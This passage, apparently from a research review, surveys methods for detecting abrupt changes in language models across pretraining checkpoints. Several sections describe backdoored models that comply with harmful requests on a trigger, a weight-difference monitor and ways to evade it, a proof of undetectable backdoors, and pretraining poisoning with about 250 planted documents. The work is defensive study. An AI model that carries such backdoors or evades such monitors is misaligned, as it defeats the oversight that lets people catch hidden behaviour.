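The estimate is close to ½ when a is large. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values Wang and colleagues used, a = 1,000 gives 0.4975. If the same weight matters on only a millionth of the text, a is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001. To shift the exponent by 1 in the example above, nβ would have to be 500,000. Hoogland and colleagues explain that a higher nβ requires smaller steps, which require larger batches and longer sampling runs.

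The sampler also needs to draw some of the affected text. Hoogland and colleagues ran it 20 times at each checkpoint, for 200 steps with 100 passages per step. That is 400,000 passages, so there is a 67% chance that none of them comes from a region that makes up a millionth of the text. They used the same batches at every checkpoint to reduce noise, which makes the LLC a statistic calculated on a fixed probe set. A region missing from one checkpoint's batches is therefore missing from all of them.

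A team can get a larger signal by choosing text with more of the affected passages. If those passages make up 1% of the sampler's text instead of a millionth, breaking the mechanism raises the average loss by 0.02 nats and shifts the exponent by 0.6. Weights with the mechanism broken are then only about 55% as likely as weights with it intact. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in the LLC of the whole model. They point to later work that gets more detail by measuring the LLC for parts of a network or on particular kinds of text, but someone has to choose those kinds of text, as in stratified sampling.

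The amount of computation is another obstacle. Estimating the LLC across all checkpoints of the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 GPU hours, although the researchers later reduced this greatly by running the sampler fewer times. Using 400,000 passages of 2,048 tokens means processing about 820 million tokens per checkpoint, or 82 billion for 100 checkpoints. That is over a quarter of the 300 billion tokens that the Pythia models trained on. Wang and colleagues consider it an open question whether their maps would be useful for larger models.

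### Features learned from activations

Sparse autoencoders are the most common way to learn features from a model's activations. They work like the crosscoder that Bayazit and colleagues used, but on a single checkpoint, and they are just as likely to miss a concept that rarely appears in their sample of text.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows how much activation analysis can depend on the number of examples. The paper studies a model trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated prompts with the trigger from those without it when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10.

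They also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark of how well different methods detect concepts. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of a concept's examples that a method finds with the share of the method's detections that are correct.

| Method | F1, half the examples positive | F1, 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.702 | 0.239 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.695 | 0.038 |
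| Flagging everything | 0.667 | 0.020 |

The last row is calculated from the definition of F1, not taken from the benchmark. Much of the fall occurs because F1 depends on how common positives are. A detector that finds 70% of the positives and wrongly flags 30% of the negatives has an F1 of 0.70 when half of the examples are positive, but only about 0.04 when 1% are, because nearly all its alarms are then false. The figures show how unreliable the sparse autoencoder's alarms become when a concept is rare, as it is for the team, but not that the autoencoder got worse at recognising the concept.

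### Directions in which the weights moved

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method starts from the weights. They study fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, and assume they have the model from before and after. For each weight matrix they calculate the difference

ΔW = W_after − W_before

and split it into its singular pieces. Each piece has an output direction, called a left singular vector. The largest pieces should correspond to the main things the model learned during fine-tuning. The researchers take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, one belonging to the attention heads and the other to the feed-forward part.

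Next they run the model on ordinary conversations. For every token, they calculate the cosine similarity (a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two vectors line up) between the model's activations and each direction. They record the lowest and highest values seen so far for each direction. If a new input produces a value outside a direction's range, they flag the input and widen the range to include it.

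False alarms become less common as inputs accumulate. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1 in n chance of being the lowest on a given direction and the same chance of being the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or about 4% for 1,000 directions and 45,000 conversations. The measured rates for models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on) were below 1%.

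The researchers tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They report flagging between 93% and 100% of completions with the trigger, but in their detailed results this holds for only eight of the nine kinds. For the other, they flagged 66.67%. That model responded to any of three triggers, two of which, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained it with rarer triggers, detection rose only to 69.70%. In an earlier version of the study, poor training data had left some models incoherent, and average detection for three kinds of backdoor ranged from 56% to 99%.

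The method can work before the behaviour appears. The researchers saved copies of some models every 100 steps during fine-tuning. The backdoors developed around step 250, but for models with a single trigger, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt at step 100.

The results were less consistent when the change covered a whole topic. The researchers tested the monitor on three models that others had trained to suppress or forget certain knowledge, using questions on those topics. It flagged 91% of completions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95.42% for one trained to block harmful content, but only 36.21% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The false alarm rate on ordinary conversations was 1.79% or lower.

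The method became unreliable without the earlier model to subtract. For five backdoored models, the researchers used the singular vectors of the final weights instead of those of the weight difference. They allowed a false-alarm rate of about 10%, compared with under 1% on average when they subtracted the earlier model.

| Model | Triggered completions flagged, with subtraction | Without subtraction |
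|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The method did no better on model 1 than flagging inputs at random. The researchers suspect that patterns left over from the random starting weights interfere with the method.

A monitor that flags a trigger when someone uses it is useful after release, but a safety case requires finding the behaviour beforehand. To find out what each direction does, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had another language model summarise those that scored highest and lowest on each direction. They found several directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In one of the models, OLMo, this material made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the same data, but no direction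 was labelled as political. The researchers suggest that some of the data may not have changed the model's behaviour.

The team acknowledges that this kind of audit can only find behaviours that appear in the conversations. The weights supply the directions without any text, but the team needs text to interpret them. If no conversation contains the trigger for a behaviour, its direction may exist, but the team won't be able to tell what it does. By the rule of three, a million random conversations are enough to be fairly sure of including a behaviour that is triggered in more than about 3 conversations per million.

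The researchers also say that someone who knew about the method could evade it, for example by shuffling the order of the model's internal dimensions, although the size of the weight difference would reveal this. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of feedforward networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can reliably detect, even with full access to the weights.

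### From fine-tuning to pretraining

A team could apply the same subtraction to two neighbouring pretraining checkpoints. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it only on fine-tuned models, and the main difference from pretraining is how much the model learns between the two copies.

Zhong and Raghunathan show that if training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on a single input, the total change has rank one. Their backdoor experiments are fairly close to this case. They fine-tuned on 1,252 examples, half of which contained the trigger, so it is not surprising that a few directions captured the backdoor.

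In pretraining, by contrast, the difference between two checkpoints can reflect a very large amount of text. Pythia has 154 public checkpoints for each run, and *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists them at step 0, at powers of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. At Pythia's batch size, 1,000 steps cover about a million passages, or 2.1 billion tokens. A trigger that appears in one passage in a million would turn up about once in that interval. For the change from that passage to be among the 20 strongest directions in a matrix, it would have to be large enough to stand out from the combined changes from all the others.

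Summing also hides when a change happened. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the differences between Pythia checkpoints as an approximate average of the updates in between, on the grounds that the learning rate changes by at most a few percent over 1,000 steps. That may be reasonable for studying the general course of training, but it mixes a change that takes 10 steps with the updates from the other 990.

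Comparing copies more often would make abrupt changes easier to detect. If the ordinary movement of the weights is random from one step to the next, it grows with the square root of the number of steps. It is therefore a tenth as large over 10 steps as over 1,000, while a change that happens within those 10 steps is just as large. The team could avoid storing all the extra checkpoints by calculating the strongest directions during training and then discarding the older copy. For a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, storing 40 directions per layer takes about 5 million numbers per comparison, compared with 7 billion for a full set of weights.

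*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) analyses the weights of seven Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, across all 154 public checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains crosscoders on weights instead of activations, using 32 checkpoints each from three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. It uses the weights that turn a model's final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row of these weights, so a rare token provides as many numbers as a common one. But these weights are used only in the last step of the computation, and a new response to a rare phrase could form entirely in earlier layers. The study's checkpoints are also far apart late in training, with only eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000, or about one every 29 billion tokens.

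The most direct test would be to plant triggers at different frequencies in an open model's training mix, compare closely spaced checkpoints, and find how rare a trigger can be and still show up in the strongest directions. Zhong and Raghunathan's triggers appeared in half of the examples, but the team with the trillion-token run would want to know what happens at one in a million.

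## Do random or unrelated inputs reveal changes they were not chosen for?

All of a language model's abilities share the same weights, so learning in one domain may change its outputs in others. If a model learns to inflect Georgian verbs, some of the weights that change also help it process English, so the probabilities it assigns in an English sentence about the weather should shift a little too. A probe with no Georgian in it might therefore reveal that the model has learned something, and a team could notice changes in topics it hadn't thought to test.

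Training on one text can change a model's responses to unrelated prompts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) trained models on one passage at a time. After learning a passage whose keyword was "vermilion", a model also used the word for the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. These prompts were unrelated to the passage, but each one called for a colour, and a chess problem would probably have shown much less change. To test whether shared parts of a network cause interference between tasks, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) froze the components that two tasks had in common and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task. Performance on the other task improved in every case, by between 2% and 84%.

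How far the effect reaches is less clear. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026), models scored 75.9% on concepts they learned alongside weakly related ones, but only 57.5% when the other concepts were closely related. Interference was strongest between similar concepts, so unrelated probes may show the weakest effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combined many training-data experiments in one pretraining run and found no evidence that they affected each other. But each experiment measured only its own outcome, so smaller effects on other outputs could have gone undetected.

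Researchers have good evidence about whether random probes can detect a change, some about whether they can identify what changed, and almost none about whether they can show that the change was abrupt.

### Did anything change?

Companies sometimes change the language models they offer over the internet without telling users, and researchers have developed cheap tests to detect this. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer et al. (2025) sent a model the single letter "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, because the provider processes each request in a batch with other people's requests. So they sent the prompt 10 times, averaged each token's log probability, and measured how far the averages had moved from those of an earlier set of 10.

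A test that uses the letter "x" as its input was tried on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The alterations included fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 ordinary conversations, deleting weights and adding random noise. The test had an AUC of 0.915. This is the chance that an altered model differs more from the original than the original differs from itself, so 0.5 would be guessing. Asking 100 algebra questions instead gave an AUC of 0.878. If repeated hourly, the algebra questions would cost about $332 a year, compared with $0.14 for the letter "x".

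The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and the prompt's content hardly mattered. The longest prompt, at 33 tokens, gave an AUC only about one percentage point higher than the shortest. The size of the change mattered more. All the methods were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

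Many providers don't reveal log probabilities, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At temperature zero, a model should always output its top-ranked token, but when two tokens are tied, small rounding differences decide which one appears. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model starts giving the same answer every time. The researchers tried 20,000 very short random prompts on each of nine models and kept those that gave more than one answer in three tries, which left between 105 and 1,182 prompts per model. Using five of these prompts, with three samples of each and 50 earlier samples per prompt for comparison, the test had an AUC of 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features such as word counts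 and needs much longer samples of text.

Both groups also monitored commercial services. The 2025 test flagged 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months, but none of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change. The 2026 test flagged 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One of these flags matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

These tests work well because a service is supposed to keep running exactly the same weights, so any difference larger than the usual noise means something has changed. During pretraining, the team already knows that the weights differ. These tests can detect one fine-tuning step on one conversation, so they would raise an alarm at every checkpoint, which tells the team no more than the fact that training was running. (The theorem on generic inputs has the same weakness.)

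Prompts that are near-tied at one checkpoint might not be near-tied at the next. A prompt that was near-tied for a model at one provider was more likely to be near-tied for the same model at another provider (odds ratio 2.40), but hardly more likely to be near-tied for a different model (odds ratio 1.07). Nobody has measured whether prompts stay near-tied across successive pretraining checkpoints.

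### What changed?

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used unrelated text to work out what a model had learned (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). They studied 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning data | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents that state a false fact | 20 | Wrong advice on baking cakes |
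| Harmful advice on one subject, which also makes the model misbehave elsewhere | 6 | Risky financial tips |
| A guessing game in which the model hides a word | 6 | "Leaf" |
| Lists of numbers that give the model a preference | 1 | Loving cats |

The researchers ran 10,000 passages of ordinary pretraining text through the model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each passage. At each position, they subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later one's and averaged the differences over all the passages. Averaging removes whatever depends on a particular passage and leaves one vector for each of the five positions, a constant shift that the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the input.

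They read these vectors in two main ways. In one, they inserted a vector into the model while it processed a meaningless prompt and looked at which tokens it predicted next. For one of the cake models, "culinary" was near the top. Depending on the type of model, another language model judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens to be relevant to the fine-tuning data. In the other, they added an enlarged copy of the vector to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks instead.

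To test how useful the tokens and altered answers were, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. GPT-5 could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. For comparison, another copy of GPT-5 received only the models' normal answers to the same 20 requests but could ask more questions. A separate language model graded each description from 1 to 5. For a model trained on a false fact, a 2 meant that the description named the topic, and higher grades required specific details.

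| What GPT-5 had | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Normal outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Reading the differences on unrelated text was far more informative than asking the models 50 questions. The scores depend on automated graders, but three different graders agreed closely on the descriptions. They agreed less on which tokens were relevant.

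The traces were also readable when the difference included a much larger change. For false facts in two of the models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the base model, which had no chat training, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. GPT-5's grades were about the same. This is encouraging for a team comparing distant checkpoints, although the narrow training came last, so no later training could overwrite it.

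Minder and colleagues think the shift exists because all the fine-tuning examples share a theme. If every document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always favouring text about cakes. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along the shift with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of them, which suggests that the shift had made predictions there worse. In the third it rose slightly, but replacing activations along other directions was also disruptive in that model.

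### What happens when the data is mixed

If the shift comes from a shared theme, adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 passages of ordinary web text. With only 4,000 passages added, the traces were much weaker, and in the smallest Llama model they were no stronger than the baseline. With 40,000, GPT-5 no longer averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, adding the vector to the model's activations produced text hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than the model's normal answers, although some relevant tokens remained in one model.

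Some of the weakening happened because the models learned less from the mixed data. The smallest Llama model, in particular, learned the false facts less well. The models trained on harmful advice are more worrying, because mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the traces while the misbehaviour largely persisted. A disposition can evidently remain after much of the evidence for it is gone. The traces had not vanished, though, since GPT-5 could still describe these models better with them than from outputs alone.

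Even the most diluted mixture is a long way from pretraining. A third of it was still about one false fact, whereas a topic in a pretraining mix might account for one passage in a million. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a constant shift of size s lowers the loss on the topic by a × s and raises the loss on all other text by b × s². If the topic's share of the data is p, the average loss is lowest when

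s = (a / 2b) × p / (1 − p)

The best shift is therefore proportional to the ratio of text on the topic to other text. That ratio was 0.5 in the most diluted mixture, and it would be about 500,000 times smaller for a topic with a share of one in a million. A model can also learn to apply the shift only to text on the topic, which would leave no trace on unrelated text. Real training is more complicated, but it pushes in that direction because every pretraining batch penalises changes that help one topic at the expense of the rest.

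Results from broader fine-tuning fit this picture. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace in the three models that Minder and colleagues tested. Adapting models to biomedical, food or satellite images left weak traces. The main exception in pretraining might be a sudden change in the training mix, such as the start of K2-Horizon's second phase, when a large share of the text may have something new in common.

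More sensitive methods might recover some of what mixing hides. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to next tokens on unrelated text, and collects the tokens that the later model consistently scores higher. The paper reports identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning even when the relevant data was mixed with normal-looking data, and separating two topics that a model had learned together. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model trained to describe activations in words. Given the differences between models' activations, this model recovered the secret word for most models that played the guessing game, and the most informative tokens came before the user's request. It was less successful than the best existing methods at detecting models trained on harmful advice. Both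 studies compared fine-tuned models with their originals.

No published study seems to have tested whether unrelated inputs reveal transitions between pretraining checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints, but on text drawn from the models' own training data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used unrelated data for a different purpose. It fine-tuned a "teacher" copy of each of eight Pythia-160M checkpoints, from steps 75,000 to 143,000, to prefer dogs, then trained a "student" copy of the same checkpoint on number sequences the teacher had generated. The amount of the preference that passed to the student peaked late in pretraining and had declined by the final checkpoint. Training this small model on number sequences could therefore change its responses about dogs, but an unrelated probe that is sensitive at one point in training may be much less sensitive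 at another.

### Was the change abrupt?

Judging whether a change is abrupt again means comparing it with the changes around it. The 2025 monitoring study did something similar for commercial services. It flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so that services with noisy outputs did not cause constant alarms. In pretraining, the recent average would include the ordinary effects of training, so the same method could in principle ignore them.

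The difficulty is that a new mechanism may disturb unrelated outputs much less than everything else the model is learning. Suppose the log probabilities on a set of random probes normally move by 0.05 nats between checkpoints, and this figure varies with a standard deviation of 0.01. A mechanism for some other topic forms and moves them by another 0.02 nats, in a direction unrelated to the ordinary movement. The total is

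√(0.05² + 0.02²) = 0.054

which is less than half a standard deviation above normal. A disturbance of 0.05 nats, as large as the ordinary movement itself, would bring the total to 0.071, or about two standard deviations. That happens by chance about twice in 100 checkpoints. As with the average loss, adding probes wouldn't help.

The assumption that the directions are unrelated has some support. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that training on maths and on question answering pushed a model's weights in nearly perpendicular directions throughout a run, although the researchers caution that this doesn't rule out interference in particular parts of the network. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) found that replacing one of the 256 passages in a single pretraining batch changed the batch's update by about 2% of its size, mostly at right angles to the original update.

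An effect on unrelated outputs can also be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), researchers taught a pretrained model facts about invented people, each assigned a real company, city, country and language at random. Its recall of unrelated older facts collapsed while it could still recall almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and later declined again. The researchers attribute the collapse to a shift shared by all the new facts, which the model reversed once it had to learn each fact separately. When the new facts were about real entities, which had more in common, recall of the older facts never recovered. A random probe might therefore show a sharp dip, but only if the team saved checkpoints during the collapse.

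The design of *Learned, Then Lost* offers a way to measure these effects in small models. Its copies were bit-for-bit identical until the step at which the researchers swapped the passage. Someone could train two such copies, add text on a new topic to one of them at shares from one in ten to one in a million, and compare their answers to random probes every few steps. Because the rest of the training would be the same, the comparison would show how strongly and how quickly learning the topic disturbs unrelated outputs. The researchers could then check whether that disturbance would stand out from the ordinary changes between checkpoints of a single run, since a team training one large model has only those checkpoints to compare.

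## What can be said about rare domains, long contexts and dispositions?

The methods described so far work best when a change affects many inputs or many weights. They are weakest on topics that rarely appear in the training mix, on very long inputs, and on dispositions that a model shows only in certain roles or after further training.

### Rare domains

If a mechanism runs on one passage in a million, 2,000 random passages will almost certainly include none that trigger it. The best measurements of this case come from an experiment in which researchers planted the rare text themselves and so knew what to look for.

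*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 models pretrained on data that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after one particular string and write normally otherwise. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, which included only the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter sizes, trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of planted documents.

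The researchers tested each model on 300 held-out excerpts, with and without the string at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but no model learned the response with 100.

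The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though their share of the data fell by a factor of more than 20. In the largest run, about 1.6 passages in a million were planted, so 2,000 random passages would have a 0.3% chance of including one. Even if the loss on every planted token fell by 5 nats, the average loss over the training mix would fall by less than a hundred-thousandth of a nat.

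Anthropic's account of the study shows when the response appeared.

| Planted documents | Share of training completed when the response began to appear |
|---|---|
| 100 | Never |
| 250 | About 45% (2 billion parameters), 55–60% (7 and 13 billion), 75% (600 million) |
| 500 | 20–25% at all sizes |

Half of 250 and a quarter of 500 are both 125, and the two largest models started to change after about 100 to 125 planted documents. The runs with 100 documents may have ended just before that point.

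In the 13-billion-parameter run with 250 documents, perplexity after the string climbed over at least a quarter of training, or about 65 billion tokens. A team that saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens would have saved several during the climb, but it would have lacked a probe containing the string. On excerpts without the string, perplexity stayed low and flat throughout.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training of the public 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from saved checkpoints, this time teaching it to switch its output from English to German when a trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the model's behaviour was preserved, and one altered model scored within about one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests. The model learned the switch about as quickly at step 142,000 of 143,000 as at step 35,000, so it is not safe to stop monitoring late in training.

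Just after the model learned the response, some strings that resembled the trigger also set it off. This largely stopped after a little more training on ordinary text, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. A team that happened to probe a similar string would therefore have had only a short time to notice the response.

The study covers simple responses and models of modest size. More complex behaviour may need more examples, according to the study, and in its tests the responses planted in pretraining did not survive later training.

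Most rare text is not planted, and models learn from it anyway. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. The biographies described six attributes of each person, such as birthplace and employer, in varying words. A model that knows nothing about individuals can still lower its loss by learning how common each birthplace is, but only to a certain level. The model reached that level quickly and stayed there for a long time before it began to link names to attributes. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so the loss stayed flat for longer when each person appeared less often.

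The model was changing during the plateau. The researchers showed this by training a new model from scratch with its attention patterns replaced by those of a saved copy of the first model. The later in the plateau the copy came from, the faster the new model learned, and with a copy from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Recall depends on attention to the name, and that attention had formed while the loss on the facts stayed level. Even a probe that tests exactly the right ability may not detect the effect of a new mechanism until long after the mechanism began to form.

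In these experiments, the models also became overconfident about people who were not in their training data as soon as they learned about the people who were. A probe set of made-up names might therefore detect the start of fact learning without containing any of the facts, though it would not show which facts the model had learned. This is an inference from an artificial dataset.

Models both learn and forget facts during pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six OLMo checkpoints and found that the models recalled common facts more reliably than rare ones, a pattern that appeared early and strengthened with training. *LMEnt* (2025) measured what models learned and forgot between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. The models learned about 8% of the facts that appeared in one to ten passages during an interval, and forgot about 5% of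 those that appeared in more than 1,000. They learned most in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest.

The average loss can improve while the model forgets facts it had learned. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 passes over a set of documents. Perplexity fell steadily and then levelled off, but factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The study found little sign of learning for rarely mentioned entities, some of which the models never learned.

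It is also unclear what makes a piece of text too rare to learn. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, learning depended on the number of documents, not their share of the data. *Hubble* (2025) reports the opposite for memorised text. Its models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, were more likely to memorise a password that appeared once if the corpus was smaller. They could also forget text that was inserted during only part of the run. The results may differ because hundreds of documents teaching one response reinforce each other, while later training can erase a single password. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports thresholds in both the mixing ratio and the size of the model. Those thresholds come from comparing different models, so they don't show how abruptly a single model changes during training.

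A team could use a forecast to decide when to look for a transition, as with Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare entities, and shows that the composition of the training data determines which phases occur and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. But this kind of forecast is possible only if someone has already studied the ability.

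The best available probe for rare domains is a stratified set, such as 100 passages from each of 10,000 listed domains. Testing every domain at 100 checkpoints takes about a million comparisons. If each domain's average has a standard error of 0.01 nats and the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.05 nats (five standard errors) should produce about 0.5 false alarms over the whole run. A real change of 0.08 nats would cross the threshold 99.9% of the time.

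The list does not help with triggers. A string of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 125 trillion forms, so the team can't try them all. Souly and colleagues needed only 300 excerpts because they knew the string. The billion tokens that a clean check of 3,000 random passages can leave unlisted are over 2,000 times as many as the planted documents contained. The team could sign something like this:

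We measured the average loss on 100 passages from each of 10,000 listed domains. Between neighbouring checkpoints, no domain's average moved more than 0.05 nats from its trend. With 95% confidence, text outside these domains makes up less than 0.1% of the training mix. We did not test for responses to particular strings.

### Long contexts

Short probes can't show how a model handles an input of a million tokens, and long probes quickly use up the token budget. A failure could be a wrong answer or a sudden change in loss since the last checkpoint. Suppose the team can run 10 million probe tokens per checkpoint and finds no failures. The table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate in that case.

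| Tokens per context | Contexts | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 26% |

The rule of three is too rough for ten contexts, so the last figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10). Lowering the bound for million-token contexts to 0.03% would take 10 billion tokens per checkpoint. Over 100 checkpoints that is a trillion tokens, as many as the training run itself. As contexts get longer, computation grows faster than the token count, because the computation for standard attention increases with the square of the context length.

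Asking several questions about each context helps only partly. The model can process a million-token document once and then answer 100 questions about it, so ten documents would give 1,000 answers. This is a good way to test whether the model can find information at different depths. But if a failure depends on the document itself, such as a conversation that slowly changes subject, the sample size is still ten.

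Long-context ability often comes from a separate stage near the end of training. The standard test, needle in a haystack, hides a short sentence in a long document and checks whether the model can retrieve it. In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the model failed this test in longer documents until the developers trained it in a context-extension phase targeting 32,000 tokens. It then found the sentence at almost every depth in documents of up to nearly 34,000 tokens, and improved further after a final annealing stage.

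*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a long-context phase in which each training step covers 48 sequences of 1,048,576 tokens, or about 50 million tokens. Finding no transitions in the earlier phases would not rule them out on inputs of this length. The loss curve is also hard to interpret across such stages. The model's loss dropped sharply when annealing began because the developers had switched datasets.

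If a long-context phase lasts 20 billion tokens and the team keeps saving a checkpoint every 10 billion, it will have two checkpoints from the stage when long-context ability develops. It would do better to save them much more often once the phase starts.

There are theoretical reasons to expect the ability to appear abruptly. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified model that has to predict an answer from one relevant token among T. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token gets a share of only 1/T. The weights that turn this token into an answer therefore learn slowly, and until they have learned something, training does not push attention towards the token. Once both have started to improve, each speeds up the other and the loss falls sharply. The time the model takes to leave the plateau is

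(√d × T / 2) × ln(ε × √d × T)

where d is the number of values that represent each token and ε is the fraction of its initial loss that the model must remove to count as having left. With d = 64 and ε = 0.8, doubling T from 512 to 1,024 makes the plateau about 2.2 times as long.

In experiments with two-layer transformers on a similar task, the length of the plateau grew as T^0.8, where T is the context length, so doubling the context made the plateau about 1.7 times as long. The plateau shrank by the same power as the relevant token appeared more often in the context, so the model left it about five times sooner when the token appeared eight times instead of once. These results come from artificial tasks, and Aoyama and colleagues found that natural text can reverse the effect of context length for induction heads.

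*STAP* (2026) shows the same pattern in a model that predicts which phone app someone will open next. Its predictions were close to random guessing for about ten passes through the data, then improved sharply between passes 11 and 15. The timing of the improvement depended strongly on the context length (R² = 0.95). This is only weak evidence about language models, since the app predictor is not one.

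The closest evidence from a large language model is the late rise in retrieval heads in OLMo-2, but the study that reported it counted the heads and did not test what the model could do with long texts. Nobody seems to have published a checkpoint-by-checkpoint record of long-context ability in a large run, so we don't know whether it develops gradually or abruptly.

Some changes at long range are gradual. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) tested retrieval within and beyond the training context length. The paper's new model was nearly perfect within that length. Beyond it, more training often made retrieval worse, which the researchers interpret as gradual overfitting to the training length. A team that probed only within the training length would see near-perfect scores at every checkpoint and miss the decline.

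A test can also be too hard to show differences between models. *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* (2026) trained models with 530 million parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and the models scored close to zero on the ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test. The researchers switched to a simpler version, which did show differences between the models. It asks the model to recover a single digit hidden in random characters, at seven depths and at context lengths from 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. One choice in the training method reduced retrieval by 4 to 8 percentage points and had less effect on the training loss. Each combination of depth and length had only ten trials. Even ten successes out of ten would leave open a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, assuming the trials are a random sample.

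Training on long contexts can also change how a model handles short ones. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, pretrained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the context length. Accuracy on closed-book questions, which test stored knowledge, peaked at a context of around 2,048 tokens and then declined. Prediction of ordinary text was best at around 8,192 tokens. The researchers argue that a model needs to store less information in its weights when it can look that information up in its context.

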